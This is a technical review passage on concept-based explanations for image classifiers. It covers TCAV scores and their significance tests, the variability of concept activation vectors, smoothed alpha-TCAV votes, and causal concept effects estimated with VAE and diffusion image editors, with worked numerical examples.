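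A score of 0.5 is neutral only in the sense that a random direction is as likely to raise the logit as to lower it, so random directions score 0.5 on average. By definition, an input with a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive. A class whose logit did not depend on the direction at all would therefore score 0, the same as a class for which stripes always lowered the logit. If the upper part of the network is linear, as it often is after the last hidden layer, the gradient is the same for every input. The sensitivities then all have the same sign, so every direction, even a random one, scores 0 or 1. A score of 1.0 at such a layer is therefore weak evidence that the concept matters.

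A concept can get a high relative TCAV score without raising the class logit. Kim and colleagues compute these scores from relative CAVs, such as one that separates stripes from dots and meshes. Suppose dots lower the zebra logit and stripes leave it unchanged. Moving from dots towards stripes then raises the logit, so stripes get a high relative score. The score shows only that stripes are better for the zebra logit than dots are, and it would be the same if stripes raised the logit and dots had no effect. When there are only two concepts, swapping them reverses the CAV, so their scores add up to 1 (unless some sensitivities are exactly zero) and cannot both be high.

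### What the significance test compares

Any two sets of pictures produce a CAV, so Kim and colleagues propose a test to screen out meaningless ones. They keep the concept pictures and repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random negatives each time. This gives 500 CAVs and 500 TCAV scores. A two-sided t-test then compares the average score with 0.5. If $R$ is the number of runs, $\bar{T}$ the average score and $d$ the standard deviation of the scores, the test statistic is

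$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{d / \sqrt{R}}.$$

The null hypothesis is that the average score over all possible draws of negatives is 0.5. The network, layer, concept pictures and class pictures stay the same across draws.

A small departure from 0.5 can be highly significant if the analyst does enough runs. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 500 runs, $t$ is 4.5 and the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true, is below 0.0001. With 30 runs for the same network and concept, the number of runs in *E-TCAV* (2026), $t$ is 1.1 and the result is not significant.

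The number of concepts tested matters too. Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, but they divide by only 2, which gives a threshold of 0.025. An audit of 20 concepts at 10 layers involves 200 tests. At that threshold, about five would be significant even if the null hypothesis were true in every test.

A more serious problem is that only the negative examples change between runs. The same striped pictures are used in all 500 runs, so if most of them show grass, each CAV points partly towards grass. The test then finds a stable response, which the analyst attributes to stripes. A classifier that cancels shared noise also does so in every run. In Pahde and colleagues' cartoon birds, for example, noise in a classifier's CAV made the network's sensitivity to wings appear negative overall, and more runs would only have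 increased confidence in the wrong sign.

The negatives also come from the same pool in every run. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes the choice of pool as rather arbitrary and shows how an adversary could use it to push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. Someone who wanted a network to appear insensitive to gender could look for a pool that gave that result, and redrawing negatives from the same pool would not expose the manipulation.

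The test can even fail at its original purpose. A meaningless concept might be defined by 50 randomly chosen photographs that happen to contain slightly more sky than photographs in general. Every run uses the same 50, so the CAVs consistently point a little towards sky, and the scores need not average 0.5. Suppose that the CAV is a difference of means, that each run uses 50 negatives and that the upper part of the network is linear. The chance variation in the concept photographs is then as large as that in each batch of negatives. Under a normal approximation, the average score over many runs is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, about 90% of such meaningless concepts would come out as significant.

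Pfau and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested colour concepts on the class "apron" and texture concepts on "great white shark". They expected no influence in either case, but every result was significant on the t-test. They attribute this to the test underestimating how much the scores of random directions vary, and to those scores not following a normal distribution. However, they chose the classes by intuition. A network could respond to the colour of aprons, so the true rate of false alarms may be below 100%.

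They recommend a permutation test instead. It repeatedly shuffles the labels of the probe set, so that the "positive" examples are a random mixture, and learns a CAV from each shuffled set. The p-value is the share of these CAVs whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real CAV's. This tests whether the concept's score is unusual among the scores of meaningless concepts, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. With their finite-step method, the permutation test gave false alarms in 5% of cases for colour and 13% for texture, and in none after correcting for the number of tests. But if the test is applied to TCAV scores and the upper part of the network is linear, the shuffled CAVs all score 0 or 1 as well, so no concept can be significant, however much the network relies on it.

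Many analysts now compare the concept's scores with those of random CAVs or random vectors instead of with 0.5, as Nicolson and colleagues do. This helps if random directions do not average 0.5 for the class. But a t-test between the two sets of scores still compares averages, so a meaningless concept with a fixed set of pictures can pass the test.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used classifiers of everyday photographs. They tested colours, textures, objects, gender and race, none of which were classes the networks predicted. Many results were expected, such as high scores for red in "fire engine", stripes in "zebra" and Siberian huskies in "dogsled". Others suggested social bias. The "female" concept was highly relevant to "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The concept "arms" scored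 higher than the alternatives for "dumbbell", which agrees with earlier work in which pictures generated to represent dumbbells included an arm holding them.

At one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras, but the significance test removed it. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes were consistently the most important texture for zebras. Texture had an influence in earlier layers, while the influence of race on the "ping-pong ball" class grew stronger towards the output.

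These results are plausible, but nobody knew in advance what the networks relied on. Fire engines in photographs are usually red, so a method that only detected which concepts appear alongside a class would produce much the same list.

To get something closer to a known answer, the researchers built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. They trained four networks on versions that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both, so they tested each one on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the object. The researchers then learned one CAV from pictures of the class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

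For cabs, accuracy without captions was high at every noise level, and the TCAV score was higher for the object than for the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the object both rose as the captions became less reliable. This is the best evidence in the paper that TCAV scores track what a network uses, because the comparison involves changing the input. It covers only four networks and two very different concepts. It also shows agreement only in ordering and trend, because a TCAV score is a share of positive signs and can't be compared directly with an accuracy. The agreement does not always hold, since TCAV gave the highest possible score to a colour with no effect in Goyal and colleagues' coloured bars.

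The researchers used the same networks to test how well people understand saliency maps. They recruited 50 people online and showed them pictures with saliency maps from networks trained with either fully reliable or fully random captions. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how important the object and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is strong evidence against using those saliency maps to judge whether the object or the caption matters more to a network. It does not show that people understand TCAV better, because no participants saw TCAV scores.

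Finally, the researchers applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for one that they do not. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a relatively high score. This finding fits the network's frequent mistake of labeling grade 1 as grade 2, and a doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight. The aneurysms are a reasonable explanation for the mistakes, but the researchers did not check it by removing aneurysms from the pictures or retraining the network.

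### Why more random pictures may not settle the score

An analyst could get a TCAV score of 0.7 with one batch of random negative examples and 0.5 with another. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, study how this variation depends on the number $N$ of random examples in a run, holding the concept examples fixed. They measure a CAV's variability by summing the variances of its entries.

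When the CAV is a difference of means, its variance falls as $1/N$. The positive average is fixed, and the variance of an average of $N$ independent random examples is the variance of one example divided by $N$. Wenkmann and Garreau prove the same rate for logistic regression, a common linear classifier, assuming among other things that the CAV converges as $N$ grows. Conceptual sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV with a fixed gradient, so its variance falls at the same rate.

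They tested this on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, using between 10 and 300 random examples ($N$) per run. They report that CAV variance fell roughly as $1/N$ in all of these settings, but their fitted curves show an exception for hinge loss, the SVM-type method that TCAV software uses by default. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the fitted variance for hinge loss was $3.01/N + 0.488$. Going from 10 to 300 random images reduces this by only 37%, because the constant term doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. For the difference of means in the same layer, the fitted variance was $7.24/N + 0.011$, which falls by 95% over the same range. Randomness in training the classifier may explain the hinge-loss constant.

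Unlike the variance of the CAVs, the variance of the TCAV scores levelled off or hardly changed in most settings as $N$ grew. Wenkmann and Garreau's intuition, which they do not prove, is that some inputs have a sensitivity at or near zero, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign.

*α-TCAV*, which shares this diagnosis, uses a simple model that makes the argument precise. For one input, let $\mu$ be the sensitivity that an analyst would find with unlimited examples. With $N$ examples, the measured sensitivity $S_N$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. The probability that the input counts as positive is then

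$$P(S_N > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. If $\mu = 0$, this is $\Phi(0) = 0.5$ for every $N$. More examples bring the measured sensitivity closer to zero, but it is still equally likely to fall on either side. The vote is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

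Sensitivities near zero eventually settle, but this can take very many examples. The table gives the probability of a positive vote when $\sigma = 1$.

| True sensitivity $\mu$ | $N = 10$ | $N = 100$ | $N = 1{,}000$ | $N = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

Testing more zebra pictures does not solve the problem either, because all the pictures in a run share one CAV. An error in that CAV can flip the sign of the directional derivative in the same direction for many pictures, and averaging does not cancel these errors out.

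This levelling off depends on the network, the class and how the analyst computes the CAV. With logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau's fits imply that the score's standard deviation would level off at about 0.04 in one ResNet-50 layer and about 0.15 in one layer of a BERT model that classifies film reviews. With the difference of means, the fit for the same BERT layer has almost no constant term, so the variance would keep falling.

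Wenkmann and Garreau advise anyone who needs a stable CAV, for example to correct a network's bias, to use the difference of means and put as many random examples as possible into one run. For a stable TCAV score, they advise dividing the examples among several runs and averaging the scores. For example, 2,000 random pictures could provide 20 runs of 100. If the runs are independent and the variance of a single score has levelled off, the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Using several runs takes more computation because each needs its own CAV. They also found that adding concept examples generally stabilised the CAVs, though these are often harder to add than random examples because someone has to label them.

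### A smooth vote instead of many runs

*α-TCAV* argues against dividing up the examples. Each run then has fewer of them, so its CAV is noisier and its votes are closer to random. If $R$ runs share $N$ examples equally, the expected vote for an input is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N/R}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

For an input with $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 2$, a single run with all the examples gives an expected vote of 0.98. Dividing the same examples among 4 runs lowers this to 0.84, and dividing them among 16 lowers it to 0.69. Averaging makes the score more repeatable but also moves it towards 0.5, by an amount that depends on the number of runs. Two studies of the same network could therefore report different scores, both stable, if they divided their examples differently.

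The proposed alternative learns one CAV from all the examples and replaces the all-or-nothing vote with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the sensitivity. The vote is still close to 1 for a strongly positive sensitivity and close to 0 for a strongly negative one, but it is about 0.5 when the sensitivity is near zero. A larger $\alpha$ makes the transition sharper. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every vote approaches 0.5, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit, the votes approach those of ordinary TCAV.

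The paper derives two settings:

$$\alpha^{\dagger} = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}, \qquad \alpha^{*} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{R-1}}.$$

With $\alpha^{\dagger}$, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive given the measured one, assuming all values were equally plausible beforehand. With $\alpha^{*}$, the expected vote is the same as if $R$ runs were averaged, without carrying out those runs.

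The noise differs from one input to another, so the method scales each vote separately. It estimates the covariance of the CAV's entries from the spread of the activations in the probe set. Combining this with an input's gradient gives $\tau$, the standard deviation of that input's sensitivity. The vote is $\Phi(S/\tau)$ for the first setting and $\Phi(S/(\tau\sqrt{R-1}))$ for the second. For an input with $S = 0.3$ and $\tau = 0.2$, these votes are 0.93 and, for $R = 5$, 0.77. For an input with $S = 0.01$ and the same $\tau$, they are 0.52 and 0.51, whereas ordinary TCAV would count both inputs as 1.

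This restores some information about size, but only relative to the noise in the CAV. A sensitivity of 0.001 with a noise level of 0.0001 still counts as a full vote, so a smooth score near 1 means the analyst can be confident about the sign, but the concept's effect may still be small.

Under the normal model, the paper proves that the $\alpha^{*}$ score for a whole class has the same expected value as the average over $R$ runs and no larger variance. For a neutral input, the variance is about a third lower. This variance does not vanish under either setting as $N$ grows, because both settings become sharper at the same rate as the noise shrinks. With $\alpha^{\dagger}$, the vote for a neutral input is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the number of examples, so its variance is 1/12 instead of the 1/4 of a coin flip. With a fixed $\alpha$, the vote would converge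 to 0.5 but lose both interpretations.

The experiments used photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and three trained networks. For total samples of 40, 160 and 400 pictures, the researchers redrew the examples 250 times and compared the methods on the same draws, using five runs for the averaged version. Ordinary TCAV was the most variable method at every sample size. The $\alpha^{*}$ score closely matched the average over five runs and had the lowest variance. The variance of the class score fell as the sample size grew for all the methods, including ordinary TCAV, unlike in many of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings. The methods ranked concepts in almost the same order as the versions they were meant to match, so the choice of method affects how certain a score looks more than which concept ranks first.

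This makes the two papers' advice easier to reconcile. Averaging over several runs is a sensible way to stabilise ordinary TCAV scores, provided the analyst reports the number of runs and the examples in each. An analyst who can estimate the noise in the CAV can get the same expected score from a single CAV, with less computation and no more variance.

In the bird experiments, the researchers also checked the direction itself by comparing the scores with the signs given by two reference CAVs, each learned from a much larger set of pictures. The pooled reference used all the examples with and without an attribute together. The balanced reference compared birds with and without the attribute within each species, then averaged over species, which reduced the influence of differences between species. The $\alpha^{\dagger}$ score agreed best with the pooled reference, while the more cautious $\alpha^{*}$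 score generally agreed better with the balanced one. As the sample grew, the error of some smoothed scores relative to the balanced reference rose slightly, because the CAV had less random noise but its direction still reflected which species had the attribute.

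## The causal concept effect

A TCAV score is only meaningful if the CAV points in the direction that changing the concept would move the activation. To measure the causal concept effect (CaCE), the analyst changes the concept in the input, and so needs neither a CAV nor access to the network's layers. The difficulty is producing inputs that differ only in that concept.

### The definition and what it depends on

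In the SCM that Goyal and colleagues use, $h$ produces the concepts and $g$ the image $I$, so the concepts can affect the classifier's output $f(I)$ only through the image. An intervention overwrites the first concept's value before $g$ runs:

$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad C_0 = a, \qquad I = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_I).$$

CaCE is the classifier's average output when every image has the concept, minus its average output when none does:

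$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)].$$

If the zebra probability averages 0.8 when every picture has stripes and 0.3 when none has them, the CaCE of stripes is 0.5. Researchers in medicine and economics call the same quantity the average treatment effect. For a concept with more than two values, the analyst compares two of them, such as red and green.

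The subscript $g$ is there because the value depends on the process that generates the images. A classifier may respond differently to the same cut-out car pasted onto every street photograph than to real cars, which vary in shape and cast shadows. The mix of other concepts matters too. Suppose adding a car raises a classifier's bicycle score by 0.4 when the car stands on a road and has no effect elsewhere. The CaCE of cars is then 0.36 for a collection in which 90% of the pictures show a road, and 0.04 for one in which 10% do. Both values are correct, so a CaCE means little unless the analyst also reports which images it averages over. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for text classifiers, makes the generating process an explicit argument of the definition. It also defines the effect for a single input, the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE), which *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for language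 models, uses.

The intervention changes one concept and leaves the others as $h$ produced them. In the street photographs where cars and bicycles go together, it adds cars to pictures without bicycles as well as to pictures with them. Both averages then cover the same bicycles, so bicycles cannot account for the difference. The non-causal baseline, CONEXP, lacks this protection:

$$\text{CONEXP}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0 = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid C_0 = 0].$$

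One way to estimate a concept's effect is to compare existing pictures that have the concept with pictures that don't, but the two groups may differ in many other ways. Statisticians often correct for such differences by comparing only cases that match on every confounder. Goyal and colleagues doubt that this can work for photographs, because nobody can list all the confounders. They change the images instead.

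### Exact effects and generated ones

Experimenters can compute the effect exactly if they generate the images themselves. In the coloured-bar dataset, Goyal and colleagues redraw each test image with the bar in the other colour, keeping its position and width. They run the classifier on both versions and average the differences in its output.

For photographs, a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative network with two halves, approximates $g$. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into a picture. Both halves also receive the picture's class label and concept label, so the code ideally holds only the remaining information, such as pose and background.

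There are two ways to get a pair of pictures from this network:

- Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder. It draws a random code, fixes the class label, and decodes twice, once with the concept on and once with it off. The estimate is the average difference in the classifier's output over many codes.
- EncDec-CaCE starts from a real picture. The encoder infers its code, and the decoder produces a new picture from that code with the concept label flipped. The estimate is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the real picture and the generated one. This makes it possible to study a chosen set of pictures, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

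EncDec-CaCE has two likely sources of error. It compares a real picture with a generated one, so blur or lost detail counts as part of the concept's effect. The encoder's input also includes the concept, so traces of it may remain in the code after the flip.

### Results on four datasets

Goyal and colleagues trained small networks on datasets of bars with different links between colour and orientation. The table gives the effect of colour on the score for "horizontal". The second-to-last column was calculated for this report as a comparison and assumes equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars.

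| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True CaCE | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | CONEXP | CONEXP if a perfect classifier ignored colour | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

In the first row, CONEXP is 0.21 even though the network does not use colour. A perfect classifier outputs 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one, so its average output on red bars is the share of red bars that are horizontal, which is $0.6/(0.6+0.4) = 0.6$. For green bars the share is 0.4, so we should expect a CONEXP of about 0.2.

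The same calculation also gives values close to CONEXP in the other rows, where the networks do use colour. With 99% and 1% red bars, a network with a true effect of 0.58 has a CONEXP of 1.00, and a network that ignored colour would have 0.98. CONEXP therefore mostly reflects the dataset and is almost no help in judging whether the network relies on colour.

The Dec-CaCE estimates were within 0.05 of the true effect in every row. The EncDec-CaCE estimates were about half the true effect in two rows and a tenth of it in the last. An auditor relying on that last estimate would have wrongly concluded that colour hardly matters.

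The second dataset, COCO-Miniplaces, consists of photographs of rooms with one object pasted in, always at the same size and place. The classifier had to distinguish bathrooms from showers. Goyal and colleagues chose these easily confused classes because classifiers trained on more distinct ones learned to ignore the object. When 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers contained the object, its true effect was 0.13, Dec-CaCE was 0.15 and CONEXP was 0.23. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the true effect was 0.69, Dec-CaCE was 0.65 and CONEXP was 0.84. EncDec-CaCE was again about half the true effect, at 0.35.

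The third dataset was coloured MNIST, in which each handwritten digit tends to have its own colour. Here the measure is the absolute change in probability, averaged over the ten digits. Across seven datasets, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058 as the link between digit and colour weakened. Dec-CaCE was 0.002–0.003 too high each time and EncDec-CaCE 0.003–0.005 too high, while CONEXP fell from 0.154 to 0.118. A deeper classifier tended to rely on colour more than a simple one. Estimates from a convolutional VAE were 8–49% closer to the truth than those from a simpler VAE.

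The last dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, and the classifier predicted whether a face was male or female. Nobody can compute the true effect of blond hair on these predictions, so Goyal and colleagues used a stronger image editor, StarGAN, as a stand-in. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men in the training data were blond, the estimates were 0.523 for StarGAN, 0.513 for EncDec-CaCE, 0.585 for Dec-CaCE and 0.752 for CONEXP. EncDec-CaCE, the worse of the two CaCE estimators on bars and pasted objects, is closest to StarGAN here, possibly because both methods compare real pictures with edited ones and so share some errors. Its agreement with StarGAN is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with a known effect would be.

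### Whether correlation explains the TCAV scores

TCAV measures a property of the network, the slope of its own logit, but correlation between concept and class can enter through the examples used to obtain the CAV. Goyal and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they attribute the high TCAV scores to that correlation. So does a later review, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), when it repeats that TCAV captures only an association.

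In the first row of the bars table, TCAV is 0.76 and the true effect is 0.00. Part of this gap arises because the two measures use different scales. A CaCE of 0 means no effect, whereas the neutral TCAV score is 0.5, so 0.76 is about halfway between neutral and the maximum. It is also unclear whether the reported scores follow the usual TCAV scale. For bars whose colour was balanced across the classes, the paper gives a TCAV score of zero and treats it as "no importance". By the usual definition, zero means that the slope was not positive for any picture, which is as extreme as a score of 1. On coloured MNIST the scores lie between 0.117 and 0.16. An average over all pairs of colours and digits could be that low, since most colours are evidence against most digits, but the paper does not explain how it combined the scores.

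Scale cannot be the whole explanation, because 0.76 and 1.00 are still far from neutral. The networks may also have responded to colour, but very weakly. Suppose making a bar red always raises the "horizontal" logit by 0.5, and that this logit, measured relative to "vertical", is 8 for horizontal bars and −8 for vertical ones. The probability then changes by less than 0.001, so the CaCE rounds to 0.00, but the slope is positive for every bar, so the TCAV score is 1.0. TCAV would then have detected a real but negligible dependence, and its fault would be that it counts the signs of the slopes and ignores their size.

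Goyal and colleagues seem to attribute the high TCAV score to a confounded probe set. If the red examples come from the biased dataset, the CAV for "red" may point partly towards "horizontal", much as red and triangles became entangled in the Elements images. The score would then be high even if colour had no effect on the logit.

The bars experiment cannot separate these two explanations. Balancing the training data removes the bias that led the network to favour red, but also removes it from any probe set drawn from the same data. To tell the explanations apart, one could keep the network trained on biased data and learn a new CAV from pairs of bars that differ only in colour. If the score moved to 0.5, the problem would be the probe set. If it stayed high while the slopes were tiny, the problem would be the sign count.

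The other rows do not help much either. TCAV and CONEXP both rank the networks in nearly the same order as the true effect does, because all three rise with the correlation that the researchers introduced.

### Two diagnostic tests

Goyal and colleagues propose two tests of the generator for cases where the true effect is unknown. Failing either test suggests that the estimates are badly wrong, but passing both does not establish that they are right.

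The positive test uses the class label itself as the concept, because changing a 3 into a 7 should have a large effect on a digit classifier. If the prediction moves entirely from one digit to another, two of the ten probabilities change by 1 and the rest stay the same, so the largest possible average change is $2/10 = 0.2$. On coloured MNIST the effect was 0.152. Goyal and colleagues count this as a pass, but it is only 76% of the maximum, about what we would see if a quarter of the changed digits did not change the prediction.

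The null test assigns a dummy concept to each picture with probability 0.5, regardless of the digit. The concept's effect should be zero, and the test measured 0.003, about as large as Dec-CaCE's errors on the same dataset. This makes sense because the measure averages absolute changes, so random errors add up instead of cancelling.

This null test is too easy in one respect, because the dummy is independent of everything else. A generator that adds cars whenever someone asks for bicycles could still pass. A harder test would use a visible concept that correlates with the class but that the classifier is known to ignore, like colour in the 60/40 bars.

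### Generators that inherit confounding

A generator learns from the same kind of data that confounds CONEXP. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their VAE might produce cars when it should produce bicycles, and they expect it to reduce confounding without removing it. Their controlled experiments are also favourable to the method. In the bars experiment, they linked colour only to orientation, the class label, which the VAE receives as a separate input, whereas photographs contain many correlated properties that nobody has labelled.

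More powerful generators have the same problem. In *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026) made images of the digits 0 and 1 on green or blue backgrounds, with a hidden variable that influenced both digit and colour. They trained a conditional VAE, a diffusion model (which generates an image by removing noise step by step) and a generative adversarial network. When they set the digit, all three models still reproduced the biased association between digit and colour.

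Better training on the same data would not solve this. Suppose half of the pictures show a 1, and 90% of those have a blue background. No one can observe what background the other pictures would have had if they had shown a 1. If the digit were set to 1 everywhere, the share of blue backgrounds could therefore be anything from 0.45, with all the other pictures green, to 0.95, with all of them blue. Chen and colleagues also trained a generator with a built-in causal model, which came closer to the right answer. Its results hardly varied between training runs, although the data allowed a wide range of answers. Stable estimates are therefore not a sign that the generator has found the true effect.

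Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove a general version of this result. Images and their labels are not enough to determine how a given picture would have looked with a different feature, even if we also know which features cause which. In their example, most of the older people in a collection of images are men, and an editor trained on it may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older. As a partial remedy, they develop an editor that is guaranteed to preserve the features a user names.

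The same thing happens when an editor moves a picture's latent code along a learned direction. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) describes a linear classifier trained to detect smiling from the latent codes of faces. If smiling is associated with sex in the data, moving along the classifier's direction changes both. A CAV learned from a confounded probe set has the same defect, so switching from TCAV to a generator does not necessarily remove it.

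### Concepts that cannot change alone

When concepts exclude each other, changing one also changes another. A bar that turns red stops being green, so the "effect of red" is the effect of red instead of green. This isn't a problem with two colours, but with thirteen, as in coloured MNIST, the effect depends on which colour red replaces.

Other concepts combine several smaller ones. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited photographs of faces to change the person's apparent sex, which they had to define through nine visible features, including facial hair, jawline and hairline. Their image editor also tended to remove makeup when it changed feminine features, so they allowed makeup to change too. They therefore measured the combined effect of all these changes, part of which may come from makeup.

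Causal links between concepts raise a different problem. Ageing turns hair grey, so it is unclear whether an "older" version of a face should have grey hair. The editor should leave the hair unchanged if the goal is to isolate age from hair colour, but let it change if the goal is to find out how the classifier would treat the same person thirty years later. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. It puts a causal model of the concepts in front of StarGAN, so that making someone older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. This gives a total effect, which is a different quantity from Goyal and colleagues' CaCE.

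The answer then depends on both the causal model and the editor. Bjøru and colleagues use a language model to set the direction of the causal links, and assume that everything outside the listed concepts is independent of them. That assumption would be false if, for example, background blur were more common in pictures of older people.

Some image editors do not offer a clear choice between these two effects. For example, the diffusion method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* is designed to preserve correlations between features when a user switches a concept on or off. This helps make the image realistic, but an analyst who wants to measure the effect of one concept needs to know which others changed with it.

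### Estimates from diffusion editors

Recent work mostly uses diffusion models to edit existing photographs, often from written instructions. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that automates this process by writing the instructions, applying them to pictures and comparing the classifier's scores. The edited images are more realistic than those of a VAE, but the analyst still has to check what each edit changed.

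Jung and colleagues had people check their edited images. They used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that follows instructions, to change apparent sex in 720 pictures from CelebA and 632 from LFW, another collection of faces. Five annotators judged each pair of original and edited pictures, and the researchers kept the pairs that at least three considered correct. This left 230 CelebA pairs (32%) and 144 LFW pairs (23%). Five new annotators then checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, apparent sex had changed correctly in 97% of the CelebA pairs and 99% of the LFW pairs. Hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96% and 94%.

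Jung and colleagues used these pairs to test a classifier that predicts blond hair on CelebA. The edit changed its prediction in 10.26% of cases. On the original photographs, the rate of blond predictions differed by up to 47.10 percentage points between men and women with the same true hair colour. Because the 10.26% counts changes in both directions, it is an upper limit on the size of the CaCE for the yes-or-no prediction on these pairs, which would reach 10.26 points only if every change went the same way. Most of the observed gap therefore seems to come from something other than the edited features. Jung and colleagues suggest properties such as hair length, which is correlated with sex but which the edit is meant to leave unchanged.

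Training a classifier to give the same prediction for both pictures in a pair gave further evidence for this. The share of changed predictions fell to 2.53%, but the gap between men and women rose to 51.01 points. An observed gap can also be smaller than the response to an edit. For a smile classifier on LFW, the edit changed 18.06% of predictions, while the gap was 7.66 points. These comparisons are rough because the gaps were measured on the full test sets, and the responses to edits only on pairs that passed the filter. Those pairs exclude faces that the editor handled badly, which the classifier may treat differently.

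Automatic filters can be much less reliable. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, used image editors to find and remove the shortcuts that classifiers rely on, such as recognising a water bird by the water behind it. On three datasets where independent detectors could check the edits, plain InstructPix2Pix altered the bird or car in 75–81% of cases when instructed to change something else. A vision-language model was used to reject such edits, but the main object had still changed in 38–81% of those it accepted. An effect estimated from these pictures would mix the effect of changing the background with the effect of changing the bird.

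Alavi protected the object by either pasting the original back into the edited picture or letting the editor repaint only the area outside it. In the pilot test, none of the accepted edits then altered the object, but many edits failed to make the intended change. On one bird dataset, the vision-language model classified 92.5% of the repainting edits as applied, while the detectors found the intended background in only 53% of the accepted ones. Failed edits pull the estimated effect towards zero. If replacing the background lowers the score by 0.4 and only 53% of the edits replace it, the average drop is about 0.21. Small objects were even harder to edit, and none of the editors could reliably add or remove a watermark.

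An editor can also change the classifier's output just by redrawing the picture. To measure this, Alavi ran null edits through the same editor, such as repainting a region according to a description of what it already showed. A concept counted as influential only if its edits changed the output more than the null edits did. This is a stricter version of the null test for the VAE, because it captures the side effects of editing. Up to 23% of the repainting nulls also changed the detected background, so the nulls include some of the effect they are meant to exclude, which makes the comparison conservative.

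*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) applies a related check to the generator alone, which should return the same picture when a concept is set to the value it already has. On CelebA, a diffusion model did very well after one pass but much worse after several. Its interventions were also slightly less effective overall than those of the other models.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that removes objects such as pacemakers from chest X-rays or rulers from pictures of skin lesions, changing only a small area of the picture. While generating the new picture, the method compares it with the original, finds where the two differ most, and restores the original everywhere else. This works for a small object such as a pacemaker, but not for a property of the whole picture, such as lighting.

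They also designed a stronger version of the positive test. They trained classifiers on datasets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases contain the shortcut, then flipped the shortcut in the same balanced set of test pictures. The estimated effect should be largest for the classifier trained on the most biased data. Since all the classifiers are tested on the same edits, blurry or imprecise edits are unlikely to produce this pattern by themselves. The test still checks only the order of the effects. Checking their size requires pictures for which the true effect is known, like the bars.

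Even a correct edit can produce a picture unlike any in the classifier's training data. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) takes this into account in studying what makes a network rate streets as safe. It makes one local change to a street photograph at a time, and a vision-language model checks that the place is the same, the change is local, the result is realistic and the intended change is plausible. The study then records the change in the network's safety score, which runs from 0 to 10. Because the network was not tuned on edited pictures, the study uses these score changes only to rank the edits, not as precise measures of their effects.

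## Conceptual counterfactuals for single predictions

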